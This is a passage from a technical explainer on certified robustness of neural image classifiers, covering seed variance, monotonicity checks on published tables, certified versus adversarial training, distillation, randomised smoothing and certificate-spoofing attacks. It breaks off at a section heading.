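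Le and Cao also checked whether seeds that did well on the first 50 images did well on the other 50. On MNIST they did, with correlations of at least 0.966. On the Mars images, the correlations ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, so a seed's advantage partly depended on the images chosen. However, ten networks are too few to measure these correlations well. By a standard calculation, a measured correlation of 0.311 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.40 to 0.79.

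Le and Cao conclude that many published improvements in certified robustness may be no larger than the variation between seeds. They surveyed 11 papers whose largest reported gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, none with a confidence interval. The MNIST spread is clearly larger than any of these gains. The evidence from the Mars images is weaker, because the standard deviation at five of the six radii was at most 6.3 points, less than the gains in five of the papers. At the sixth radius it was 11.8 points, which is larger than all the gains but not significantly larger than the biggest one (p = 0.17).

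These ten networks also had ordinary training, while the surveyed papers study methods meant to improve certified robustness, which may vary less between seeds. One such method is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports results from five seeds for each of five earlier ways of training smoothed classifiers. The standard deviation of the average certified radius was below 0.5% of the mean on MNIST and at most about 4% on CIFAR-10. These results don't contradict Le and Cao's, because an average over all images is less sensitive than the share verified at one radius, but they suggest that the MNIST spread may not be typical.

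Le and Cao describe their work as preliminary and plan to test more seeds and architectures. Their results show that a count from one training run can be a poor guide to a training method, but not how large the variation is for other methods or larger networks.

They also warn against training several networks and reporting only the one with the highest count, which would bias a comparison of training methods. Someone who wants to deploy a single network can reasonably choose the best one, but should then count again on new images, because part of its lead may be luck.

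### The monotonicity check

Readers can check some tables without running any software, because true robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows if the network and images are fixed. The ball of radius 0.01 around an image lies inside the ball of radius 0.08, so a network that is robust at 0.08 for that image is also robust at 0.01. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues use this property to define the critical radius in *Robustness Margin*.

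The number of verified samples should not rise as the radius grows, because a proof at a larger radius also covers every smaller one. In MathWorks' example, the counts for both networks fell as the radius rose from 0 to 0.1. At radius 0, the only input to check is the clean image, so the count should equal the number of images classified correctly.

The count of verified samples can rise slightly as the radius grows, because a verifier can fail at one radius and succeed at a larger one. A query may run out of time, or the approximation may change abruptly. For each unstable ReLU, CROWN chooses a lower bounding line with slope 0 or 1, depending on the range of the ReLU's input. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) describes the jump when CROWN switches between the two lines, and *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) notes that a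 minor change in the input range can therefore change the output bounds a lot. Researchers can remove these rises by counting an image as verified at every radius up to the largest one with a proof.

### A table that fails the check

In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) present a system that runs FGSM and an iterative version of it, then tries to prove robustness with CROWN-type bounds if the attacks fail. They tested three MNIST networks at five radii, with 512 random test images per radius and a limit of 60 seconds per image. The table gives the percentage of images verified, with each network's training radius in brackets.

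| Training | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IBP (1/255) | 18 | 47 | 77 | 78 | 75 |
| PGD (2/255) | 30 | 43 | 63 | 65 | 60 |

The share of images verified for the network trained with interval bounds (IBP) rises from 18% at radius 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. If the proofs at 0.08 are correct and both figures describe the same network, about 78% of images must also be robust at 0.01, and the verifier failed to prove this for most of them.

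Deshmukh and colleagues do not comment on the rise. Several things could have caused it:

- **Different images.** Each radius had its own random sample, but with 512 images the sampling error is only about 4 points either way. It could explain the change from 77% to 78%, but not a rise of 60 points.
- **Verifier failures.** A jump in CROWN's approximation could affect some images, but linear bounds generally become tighter in smaller balls. Time-outs are also unlikely, because the bounds took about 0.2 seconds per image at radius 0.08.
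- **Different networks.** The figures in one row may come from networks with different training.
- **A mistake in the radius or the count.** The program may have scaled the radius wrongly at some settings, or counted some images as verified without a valid proof.

The IBP row in *Veriphi* may combine results from several networks, judging by descriptions of related networks on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The uploader, ludwigw, cites the paper in these descriptions but does not say whether they are one of its authors. For *TRM MNIST IBP (ε=0.15)*, ludwigw lists verified shares of 78% at radius 0.08 and 75% at 0.1, the same as in the paper's IBP row, but 61% at 0.06, where the paper has 77%. This network was also trained at radius 0.15, while the paper gives 1/255. For *TRM MNIST IBP (ε=0.01)*, ludwigw lists 68% at radius 0.01, where the paper has 18%.

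That would not explain everything, because the figures for individual networks on Hugging Face rise too. Between radii 0.06 and 0.08, one IBP network goes from 61% to 78% and the other from 61% to 75%. For networks trained with PGD, ludwigw's *TRM MNIST PGD (ε=0.15)* lists a rise from 48% to 63%, and *TRM MNIST PGD (ε=0.20)* lists one from 45% to 60%. A scaling mistake is also plausible, because all three descriptions under ludwigw's name give the training radius in two incompatible ways. One, for example, gives it as both 0.15/255 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, which differ by a factor of 255.

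The paper's CIFAR-10 results pass the monotonicity check. For the PGD-trained network, the verified share falls from 94% at radius 0.001 to 58% at 0.008. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so if the 94% is a share of all sampled images, the network must classify at least 94% of the clean images correctly, compared with 87.14% for Mądry's adversarially trained network. Deshmukh and colleagues do not report clean accuracy. They may have left misclassified images out of the denominator or checked the predicted label instead of the true one.

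One of the paper's main conclusions is that IBP training works better than PGD training on MNIST. The figures from 0.04 to 0.1 support this, but those at 0.01 favor PGD training. Until someone explains the rise, the MNIST table is weak evidence for either ranking.

### Robustness distributions

Even an exact count at one radius can give an incomplete picture, because which of two networks looks more robust can depend on the radius. Bosman and colleagues compared two MNIST networks on training images that each classified correctly. At radius 0.012, the first was robust on 100% of its images and the second on 93%. At 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%.

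A robustness distribution avoids this problem by recording the critical radius of every image. Bosman and colleagues built them for 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, and left out any that the network misclassified. They then searched a list of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, as follows:

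1. Run a complete verifier at two radii at once, dividing the remaining range into three parts.
2. If it proves robustness at one radius, discard all smaller radii. If it finds a counterexample, discard all larger ones.
3. Cancel any query that is no longer needed and repeat with the remaining radii.
4. Stop when a proof and a counterexample are at neighbouring radii, and record the radius with the proof.

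The search relies on monotonicity, which makes each query's result apply to a whole range of radii. It averaged 11.8 queries per image in tests on the training images. Running two queries at a time instead of one cut the average waiting time by 31% but used more total processor time.

Each query had a one-hour limit. In 61 of 2,301 cases (2.6%), the verifier ran out of time or memory at a radius that affected the result, which left a wider gap between the largest radius proved robust and the smallest radius with a counterexample. The searches took 8,132 processor-hours in total, or about 3.5 per image-network pair.

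For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical radii were compatible with a log-normal distribution. Bosman and colleagues used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the fitted one. With 100 images, the test can miss moderate differences, so passing it does not prove an exact fit. With samples of 400 images for five of the networks, the test no longer supported the fit. The team attributes this to the test being too strict for large samples, especially when the radii come from a fixed list.

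If a log-normal curve fits the critical radii well enough, its mean and standard deviation describe robustness at every radius. On one network, the critical radii of the training images had a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal curve with these values has a median of about 0.064 and implies that the network is robust on about 83% of correctly classified images at radius 0.04, and on 95% at 0.028.

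Kielhöfer and colleagues propose reporting this last kind of figure, which they call the robustness margin. It is the radius at which the network is robust on a chosen share of correctly classified images, such as 95%. They also give a confidence interval that does not assume a log-normal curve. With 100 images, this interval runs from the second-smallest to the eleventh-smallest critical radius. In tests on three MNIST networks, they needed about 200 images to rank two networks reliably this way, or about 100 if they assumed a log-normal curve.

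The distributions are much harder to obtain for larger networks and for adversarially trained ones. Bosman and colleagues used the same one-hour limit on several such networks. In the table, "incomplete" is the share of images for which the verifier ran out of time or memory between the largest proved radius and the smallest radius with a counterexample. "No answer" is the share for which no query succeeded at any radius. The mean gap is the average distance between the proved radius and the counterexample radius, taken over images with at least one answer.

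| Network | Training | Incomplete | No answer | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Ordinary | 5% | 0% | 0.002 |
| MNIST, convolutional | PGD at 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Ordinary | 44% | 30% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | PGD at 8/255 | 30% | 62% | 0.023 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | PGD at 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |

A gap of 0.048 is about 12 grey levels, more than the common test radius of 8/255. Bosman and colleagues therefore plot two curves for each network, one from the proofs and one from the counterexamples, and shade the area between them. The height of the shaded area at any radius is the share of images with at least one answer whose robustness remains undecided at that radius.

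## How training changes the gap between attack and proof

Two networks with the same layers can have almost the same accuracy under attack and still differ greatly in how many images a verifier can prove or disprove robustness for. The difference comes from their weights, which depend on the loss that training minimised. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound.

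### The two objectives

Ideally, training for robustness would minimise the worst-case loss,

L*(x) = the maximum of L(x′) over all x′ in the ball,

averaged over the training images. Calculating L* exactly is as hard as complete verification, so training methods use a substitute. Adversarial training runs an attack, usually PGD, and minimises the loss on the attacked image. Since that image is one point in the ball, its loss cannot exceed L*(x).

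Certified training relies on the fact that cross-entropy depends only on the margins:

L = log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …),

where m_j is the margin over rival j. The loss rises whenever a margin falls, so replacing each margin with a verifier's lower bound gives a loss of at least L*(x). Most current methods get these bounds from IBP, because tighter bounds have tended to make training harder.

In the one-pixel network from the section on small radii, FGSM found a margin of 0.05 at radius 0.25. The true lowest margin was −0.05, and the interval bound was −0.55. The corresponding losses are 0.67, 0.72 and 1.01. Adversarial training would adjust the weights to reduce the FGSM loss of 0.67, and certified training would adjust them to reduce the interval-bound loss of 1.01.

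Certified training can reduce its loss without changing the function that the network computes. In an earlier example, the next layer added two active units, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the interval bounds were twice as wide as necessary. A single unit that computes 2x₁ gives the same output with exact bounds. The loss on an attacked image is the same for both versions, so adversarial training does not favor either. The certified loss is lower for the single unit, so certified training favors weights that a verifier can bound tightly.

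### Fewer unstable ReLUs

Two small convolutional MNIST networks show the effect. Tjeng and colleagues compared their verification times at radius 0.1. One network was trained with certified training using Wong and Kolter's linear bounds, and the other with adversarial training using PGD.

| Average per image, or share of test images | Certified training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs on throughout the ball | 1,553 | 3,383 |
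| ReLUs off throughout the ball | 3,130 | 875 |
| Possibly unstable ReLUs | 121 | 546 |
| Verification time | 3.5 s | 136 s |
| Clean accuracy | 98.11% | 99.04% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 95.89% | 95.90% |
| True robust accuracy | 95.62% | 92.79% to 95.79% |

PGD results for the two networks differ by one image in 10,000, so they don't reflect the difference in verification time. The verifier settled every image on the certified network but left 3% undecided on the adversarially trained one, even with 20 minutes per image. The adversarially trained network could therefore be slightly more robust than the certified one or almost three percentage points less robust.

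Certified training left 65% of the ReLUs off throughout the perturbation ball, compared with 18% for adversarial training. A ReLU that stays off outputs zero, so it adds no uncertainty to the next layer. Switching units off is therefore an easy way to tighten the bounds, although it leaves fewer units to tell the classes apart.

Adversarial training also makes networks somewhat easier to bound. In their work on catastrophic overfitting, De Palma and colleagues found that networks trained with more attack steps had a lower IBP loss, although training never used that loss. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. On MNIST, adversarial and certified training both left far fewer unstable ReLUs than ordinary training. At radius 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many as EDAC, a recent adversarial training method.

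### Mixing attacks and bounds

Training on the IBP bound alone greatly reduces clean accuracy, so newer methods combine it with an attack. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) introduced MTL-IBP, the weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss described earlier. Setting the weight w on the IBP loss to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives IBP training. In the one-pixel example, w = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.84, and w ≈ 0.15 happens to give the true worst-case loss of 0.72. With a smaller w, the mixed loss is below the worst case, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates come from a verifier that runs after training, and their validity does not depend on how the network was trained.

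Several other methods mix attacks and bounds in different ways:

- CC-IBP averages the attacked image's margins with their IBP lower bounds, then computes the loss from the result.
- SABR applies IBP to a small box around the attacked image instead of the whole ball.
- TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest.
- STAPS is TAPS applied to SABR's small box.

The best weight w on the bound depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best compromise for MTL-IBP at a w between 0.001 and 0.01 for 2/255, and at about 0.5 for 8/255. Clean accuracy fell steadily as w rose. Certified accuracy often rose at first, because the verifier could prove more, and then fell, because the network classified fewer images correctly.

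In the same study, the values of w that worked best did not make the training loss match the true worst-case loss. The study estimated the worst-case loss by running branch and bound on 100 held-out images. For the networks with the best combined clean and verified loss, the training loss was higher than this estimate at 2/255 and lower at 8/255.

Of the six certified training methods that Mao and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP had both the highest certified accuracy and the most unstable ReLUs. Its certified accuracy was 64.41%, against 55.99% for IBP. Between 1.53% and 3.42% of its ReLUs were unstable, against 0.97% to 1.26% for IBP. The lower figure in each range counts ReLUs that switched among 50 random images in the ball, and the upper figure counts those that interval bounds could not prove stable. Branch and bound can split a moderate number of ReLUs, so training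 can leave some unstable to get a more accurate network.

### Results on the same architecture

The next table gives Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results in percent, all on CNN7. CROWN-IBP is certified training that replaces some interval bounds with linear ones.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
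| PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | ≈0 | 78.71 | 35.93 | ≈0 |
| EDAC | 89.18 | 72.42 | ≈0 | 78.95 | 42.48 | ≈0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.28 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.77 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 62.62 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.69 | 35.25 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 66.09 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.54 | 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

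PGD and EDAC networks were tested with AutoAttack, while the certified networks were tested with PGD combined with the counterexample search of the verifier MN-BaB. Mao and colleagues consider the two attacks about equally strong, with the second slightly stronger on certified networks.

The "≈0" entries rest on very little evidence. MN-BaB failed to certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, which is statistically consistent with up to about 31% of images being certifiable. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) tested 500 images on similar adversarially trained networks, with ten minutes per image, and certified 1.2% of them at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

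Differences of about a point between certified methods deserve caution, even apart from the variation between training runs. Mao and colleagues raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from a published 52.85% to 55.99% just by correcting the implementation and tuning the settings. According to De Palma, researchers in this field commonly tune on the same images they use for the final evaluation, which makes results look somewhat better than they would on new images.

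### What a narrower gap costs

At 2/255, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is about 70 points for an EDAC network and 3.3 points for MTL-IBP. The gap is smaller for MTL-IBP mostly because its certified accuracy is higher, but its accuracy under attack is also 4.7 points lower, and its clean accuracy is 10.4 points lower.

IBP narrows the gap further, to 0.1 points, but its certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are both much lower than MTL-IBP's. A narrow gap shows only that the true robust accuracy is known precisely. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has no gap, because its certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are both 10%.

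The EDAC network may not be more robust than the MTL-IBP one, since 72.42% is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. The true figure could be below 64.41% only if AutoAttack missed at least 801 of 2,477 vulnerable images, or 32%. The single PGD run that Tjeng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 at the same radius missed 15%, and AutoAttack is stronger. This suggests that the EDAC network is more robust, but the comparison is imperfect because Tjeng's network came from certified training, which usually also makes adversarial examples easier to find.

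At 8/255, certified training mainly reduces clean accuracy. SABR's accuracy under attack is slightly higher than that of PGD training (36.11% against 35.93%), but its clean accuracy is 26 points lower. EDAC's accuracy under attack is about six points higher than that of any certified method.

On MNIST, the trade-off between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack nearly disappears. At radius 0.3, a TAPS-trained network reached 93.95% certified accuracy, while a PGD-trained network had 93.83% accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the TAPS network is certain to be robust on more of the test images than the PGD network. EDAC still had a higher accuracy under attack, 95.02%.

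Certified training can raise accuracy under attack at large radii. De Palma and colleagues, in the work on catastrophic overfitting, found that shallower networks trained with pure IBP on CIFAR-10 had higher accuracy under attack at large radii than those trained with ten-step PGD.

### Is the guarantee worth it?

Researchers who value certificates point out that later attacks have broken many defences. De Palma and colleagues say the risk of such a failure casts doubt on using networks without a guarantee where safety is critical. They add that robustness against strong sets of attacks is considered enough for many practical purposes.

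The case for higher measured robustness rests partly on clean accuracy, because most systems process mainly ordinary inputs. Suppose attackers control a share q of the inputs and, as a worst case, every attack on the EDAC network succeeds. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network has the higher guaranteed accuracy overall only if

(1 − q) · 78.82 + q · 64.41 > (1 − q) · 89.18,

which requires q to be above about 14%. At 8/255, the same calculation gives 41%. If AutoAttack's figures are close to the truth, the EDAC network is better at any q.

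An average like this counts every error equally, which is reasonable for sorting holiday photographs but not when an attacker could cause an accident by exploiting one error. In that case, a designer may accept more ordinary errors, which testing can reveal in advance, in exchange for a limit on what an attacker can do.

The guarantee covers only the balls around the verified test images, and De Palma notes that branch and bound is too slow to check each new input in real time. A user of the MTL-IBP network would therefore know that 64.41% of the test images are robust at 2/255, but would often not know whether a new image is robust.

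### Comparisons across networks

Changing the architecture can matter more than changing the training loss. SortNet is 1-Lipschitz by design, which means no score can change by more than the largest pixel change. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the margin between two scores can fall by at most 2ε. Every correctly classified image whose margins all exceed 2ε is therefore robust, and proving this doesn't require branch and bound.

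De Palma lists SortNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 40.39%, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. This certified accuracy is about five points above the best for CNN7 in the table. SortNet is also provably robust on more test images than the PGD-trained CNN7 classifies correctly under attack (35.93%), though it classifies far fewer clean images correctly. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is only 56.94%, well below MTL-IBP's.

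Certified accuracy has risen considerably since the first exact tests. Tjeng and colleagues certified 49.80% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 22.40% at 8/255, using different networks trained with earlier certified training methods.

Accuracy under attack also depends on the network. On CNN7, the highest AutoAttack accuracy at 2/255 is 73.62%, from a purely adversarial method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The highest at 8/255 is EDAC's 42.48%. Pan's low-compute training method, described earlier, reached 50.45% at 8/255 with a different setup. SortNet's 40.39% comes from a different network than Pan's result, so the difference between the two figures would not give the uncertainty about either network.

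The gap is even larger on ImageNet. In 2023, De Palma and colleagues cited an accuracy of 57.70% under attack at radius 4/255, while the best certified accuracy was 9.54% at radius 1/255 on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. De Palma's 2026 method raised the certified accuracy to about 14%. The attack and certified results come from different networks, image sizes and radii.

### Learning from robust teachers

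Two methods from 2026 try to ease the trade-off with knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns partly from the outputs or internal values of a teacher network. Both methods use the CNN7 architecture for teacher and student. The teacher is adversarially trained, and verifiers can hardly certify it.

De Palma's CC-Dist adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss. The penalty compares the student's features, the values that enter its last layer, with the teacher's features on the clean image. For each student feature, CC-Dist calculates a range that combines the value on the attacked image with the IBP bounds, weighted by the same w as the main loss. It then penalises the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of the range. This draws the student's features towards the teacher's and keeps the ranges narrow.

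AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, instead changes the attack term of MTL-IBP:

(1 − w) · KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + w · IBP loss.

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. With ordinary labels, the loss on the attacked image keeps falling however large the margins grow. A teacher sets a finite target margin. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.70 and "dog" 0.20, the target is log(0.70/0.20) ≈ 1.25. The paper suggests that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

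The table compares both students with their teachers on CIFAR-10, in percent. The CC-IBP and CC-Dist figures are averages of six runs.

| Network | Clean, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher for CC-Dist | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| CC-IBP, no teacher | 79.83 | 69.03 | 63.51 | 54.13 | 36.06 | 34.89 |
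| CC-Dist | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| Teacher for AD-CERT | 88.67 | 72.41 | ≈0 | 73.55 | 41.99 | ≈0 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

At 2/255, CC-Dist improved all three measures by more than the variation between runs. It recovered about a fifth of the clean accuracy and more than a third of the AutoAttack accuracy that CC-IBP had lost relative to the teacher. At 8/255, it recovered only about 4% of the lost clean accuracy, and the changes in the other two measures were too small to distinguish from chance. Distillation therefore eases the trade-off mainly at the smaller radius.

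CC-Dist also widened the gap at 2/255, from 5.5 to 6.2 points, because accuracy under attack rose more than certified accuracy. De Palma estimates that verifying the student on the whole test set takes about 30 hours, compared with 20 for CC-IBP.

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks in these comparisons, but in the CNN7 table it leads MTL-IBP by only 0.67 points at 2/255 and 0.43 at 8/255. The 95% range for CC-Dist's average at 8/255 was half a point in either direction, so the 0.43-point lead could easily be chance.

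The two papers disagree about whether the student should copy the teacher's features or its scores. De Palma found that copying features gave a certified accuracy of 64.60% at 2/255, compared with 63.65% for a score-based loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports the reverse when both methods use the same teacher and settings, with 65.20% for the score-based AD-CERT and 59.80% for the feature-based CC-Dist. The settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and the paper acknowledges that more tuning could help CC-Dist. De Palma's score-based loss also differed from AD-CERT's. Even in the second comparison, CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, so part of the disagreement is about whether to favour those measures or certified accuracy.

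A student does not automatically inherit its teacher's robustness. In a test without certified training, a student trained to match its teacher's probabilities only on clean images had 30.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. At 8/255, the student's accuracy was 0.52%. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on attacked images came within about a point of the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy or exceeded it. A student trained to match the teacher's features on attacked images exceeded the teacher's accuracy at 2/255 but fell five points short at 8/255. A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, De Palma tried a teacher with a different, 18-layer architecture that was about four points more accurate under PGD than the CNN7 teacher. Its student had lower clean and certified accuracy, though De Palma thinks training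 the larger teacher for longer might change this.

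## How an attack can succeed on a certified image

A certificate guarantees that a particular network gives a particular label to every image in a particular set. Most attacks that appear to defeat a certificate use an image outside that set, so the certificate is still true. A few use an image inside the set, and these usually succeed because of rounding in computer arithmetic or a bug in the verifier. In those cases the certificate is false for the network that the attacker ran.

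### Attacks outside the certified set

The simplest way for an attack to succeed on a certified image is to exceed the certified radius. *FocusBranch* certifies networks against changes to at most ε pixels, where each changed pixel can take any valid value. It shows images that the verifier certified at ε pixels and for which a mixed-integer solver found an adversarial example with ε + 1 changed pixels. The two results are consistent, and together they show that the minimum number of pixels an attacker has to change is ε + 1. Allowing one more pixel also gives the attacker many more combinations to choose from. There are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels from a 784-pixel digit, and about 130 times as many ways to choose six.

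An attack can also use a different norm from the certificate. Turning one black pixel white changes the image by 1 in the L∞ norm, far outside a ball of radius 0.1, but uses only one pixel of an L0 budget. Conversely, changing every pixel by 0.1 stays inside the L∞ ball but exceeds any small L0 budget.

An attack can succeed on a certified image if the attack and the certificate use different norms. The L2 distance between two images is at least the largest change to any single value, and at most √n times that change for images with n values. An L∞ certificate at radius r is therefore also an L2 certificate at r, but an L2 certificate at radius R covers L∞ changes only up to R/√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an L2 certificate at 0.5 covers L∞ changes up to 0.009, or about 2.3 grey levels. An L∞ attack at 8/255 can move the image by an L2 distance of up to 1.74, so it can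 succeed without contradicting that certificate.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a different kind of L2 certificate that is easy to misread. It turns an ordinary network, called the base network, into a smoothed classifier. This classifier adds separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of an image, runs the base network on them and returns the most common label. It abstains if the votes are too evenly split. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes randomised smoothing as the first method to certify classifiers for ImageNet.

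Suppose the base network gives one label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. If the image then moves by an L2 distance d, the old and new clouds of noisy copies still overlap heavily, so the share cannot fall far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that it stays at or above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is more than one half as long as d is below

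R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. At a distance of 0.2, the label would still receive at least 68% of the votes.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit from a sample. If all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. The remaining 0.1% chance of error means that certifying 1,000 images could produce about one false certificate on average.

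The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base network, so it isn't contradicted if PGD finds an image within 0.32 that the base network misclassifies. The base network could even misclassify every image in the certified ball. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 14, so practically none of the votes come from inside a ball of radius 0.32. To refute the certificate, an attacker would have to find an image in the ball that the smoothed classifier labels differently, and confirm this with a large new sample of noise.

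### Certificates for the wrong label

If a system accepts only images it can certify, an attacker can look for an altered image that the system misclassifies but still certifies. As an earlier section showed, the attacker's change must then be larger than the certified radius of the altered image.

Ghiasi and colleagues designed the Shadow Attack to make large changes that are hard to notice. Instead of limiting the size of the change δ, it minimises

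spoofing loss + λ₁ · C(δ) + λ₂ · TV(δ) + λ₃ · D(δ).

C grows with the average change in each colour channel. TV, the total variation, grows when neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, and D grows when red, green and blue change differently. Together, these terms favour smooth patches of lighter and darker shading. The weights λ control how much each term counts.

The spoofing loss depends on the type of certificate. Against randomised smoothing, it is the average loss for a chosen wrong class over 400 noisy copies of the image, so lowering it increases the votes for that class. The table gives the average certified L2 radius for clean images and for attacked images that received the wrong label.

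| Dataset | Noise σ | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger certificates than the right ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, they did so only at the lowest noise level, and by a small margin. The team tried only ten wrong classes for each ImageNet image, so a full search might have found larger radii.

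Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, the certified training method that combines interval and linear bounds. This attack used the same bound as the training, but adjusted the image instead of the network's weights. The next table gives the share of clean images that the networks labelled correctly and certified, and the share of attacked images that they labelled wrongly and certified.

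| Networks | Radius | Clean, correct and certified | Attacked, wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 small | 2/255 | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 8 large | 2/255 | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 9 small | 8/255 | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8 large | 8/255 | 28.8% | 32.7% |

These shares come from the error rates in the paper's table. The paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15% at 2/255, which does not match the table. According to the table, a system that trusted every certified image would have accepted attacked images slightly more often than it accepted clean ones with the right label.

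All these certificates are true, because the label is constant in the ball around the attacked image. The evidence that people would overlook the changes is weaker, because Ghiasi and colleagues show example pictures but report no test with human viewers.

### The dispute over small-norm certificates

Critics conclude that certificates for small balls offer little security. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) argues that certificates cannot distinguish clean images from adversarial ones, and that presenting them as protection can give users a false sense of security. It also reports that certificates can help attackers. Its attack found the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. An attacker could use certificates in two ways. A certified radius of 0.3 proves that no image within 0.3 gets a different label,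 so the attacker can skip that region. Once the attacker finds a misclassified image, the certificate around it shows how far they can move back towards the clean image while keeping the wrong label.

A more basic objection is that real attackers have no reason to stay inside a small ball. They need a change that people overlook or tolerate, and many such changes, such as shifting the image by one pixel or adding smooth shading, are large in every common norm. Certified training also lowers clean accuracy. On this view, the designer accepts many ordinary errors to block one kind of attack when attackers can use other kinds.

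Supporters of small-radius certificates can reply that robustness in a small ball is a minimum requirement. If a network mislabels an image after a change of two grey levels, it also fails any broader test that includes such changes. A valid certificate proves that no attack within the certified radius can change the network's label for that image.

Le and Cao, in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, add that small changes can also occur without an attacker, for example through sensor noise. An L∞ certificate at 0.1 for a 784-pixel digit would cover Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 about 95% of the time, because a pixel would have to deviate by more than four standard deviations to exceed the certified radius. But noise alone is a weak reason to compute a worst-case proof. If a network correctly labels 3,000 randomly noisy copies of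 an image, its error rate under that noise is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, and this test takes far less computation than a proof.

Much of the disagreement is about how people use certificates. Spoofing defeats a system that treats a certificate for an incoming image as evidence that the label is right. It does not affect certified accuracy, because a tester knows the true label of every test image. If the clean image has a certificate for its correct label at ε, the attacker must change the image by more than ε to change the predicted label. How much this helps depends on whether a person or another part of the system would detect the larger change.

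### When rounding makes a proof false

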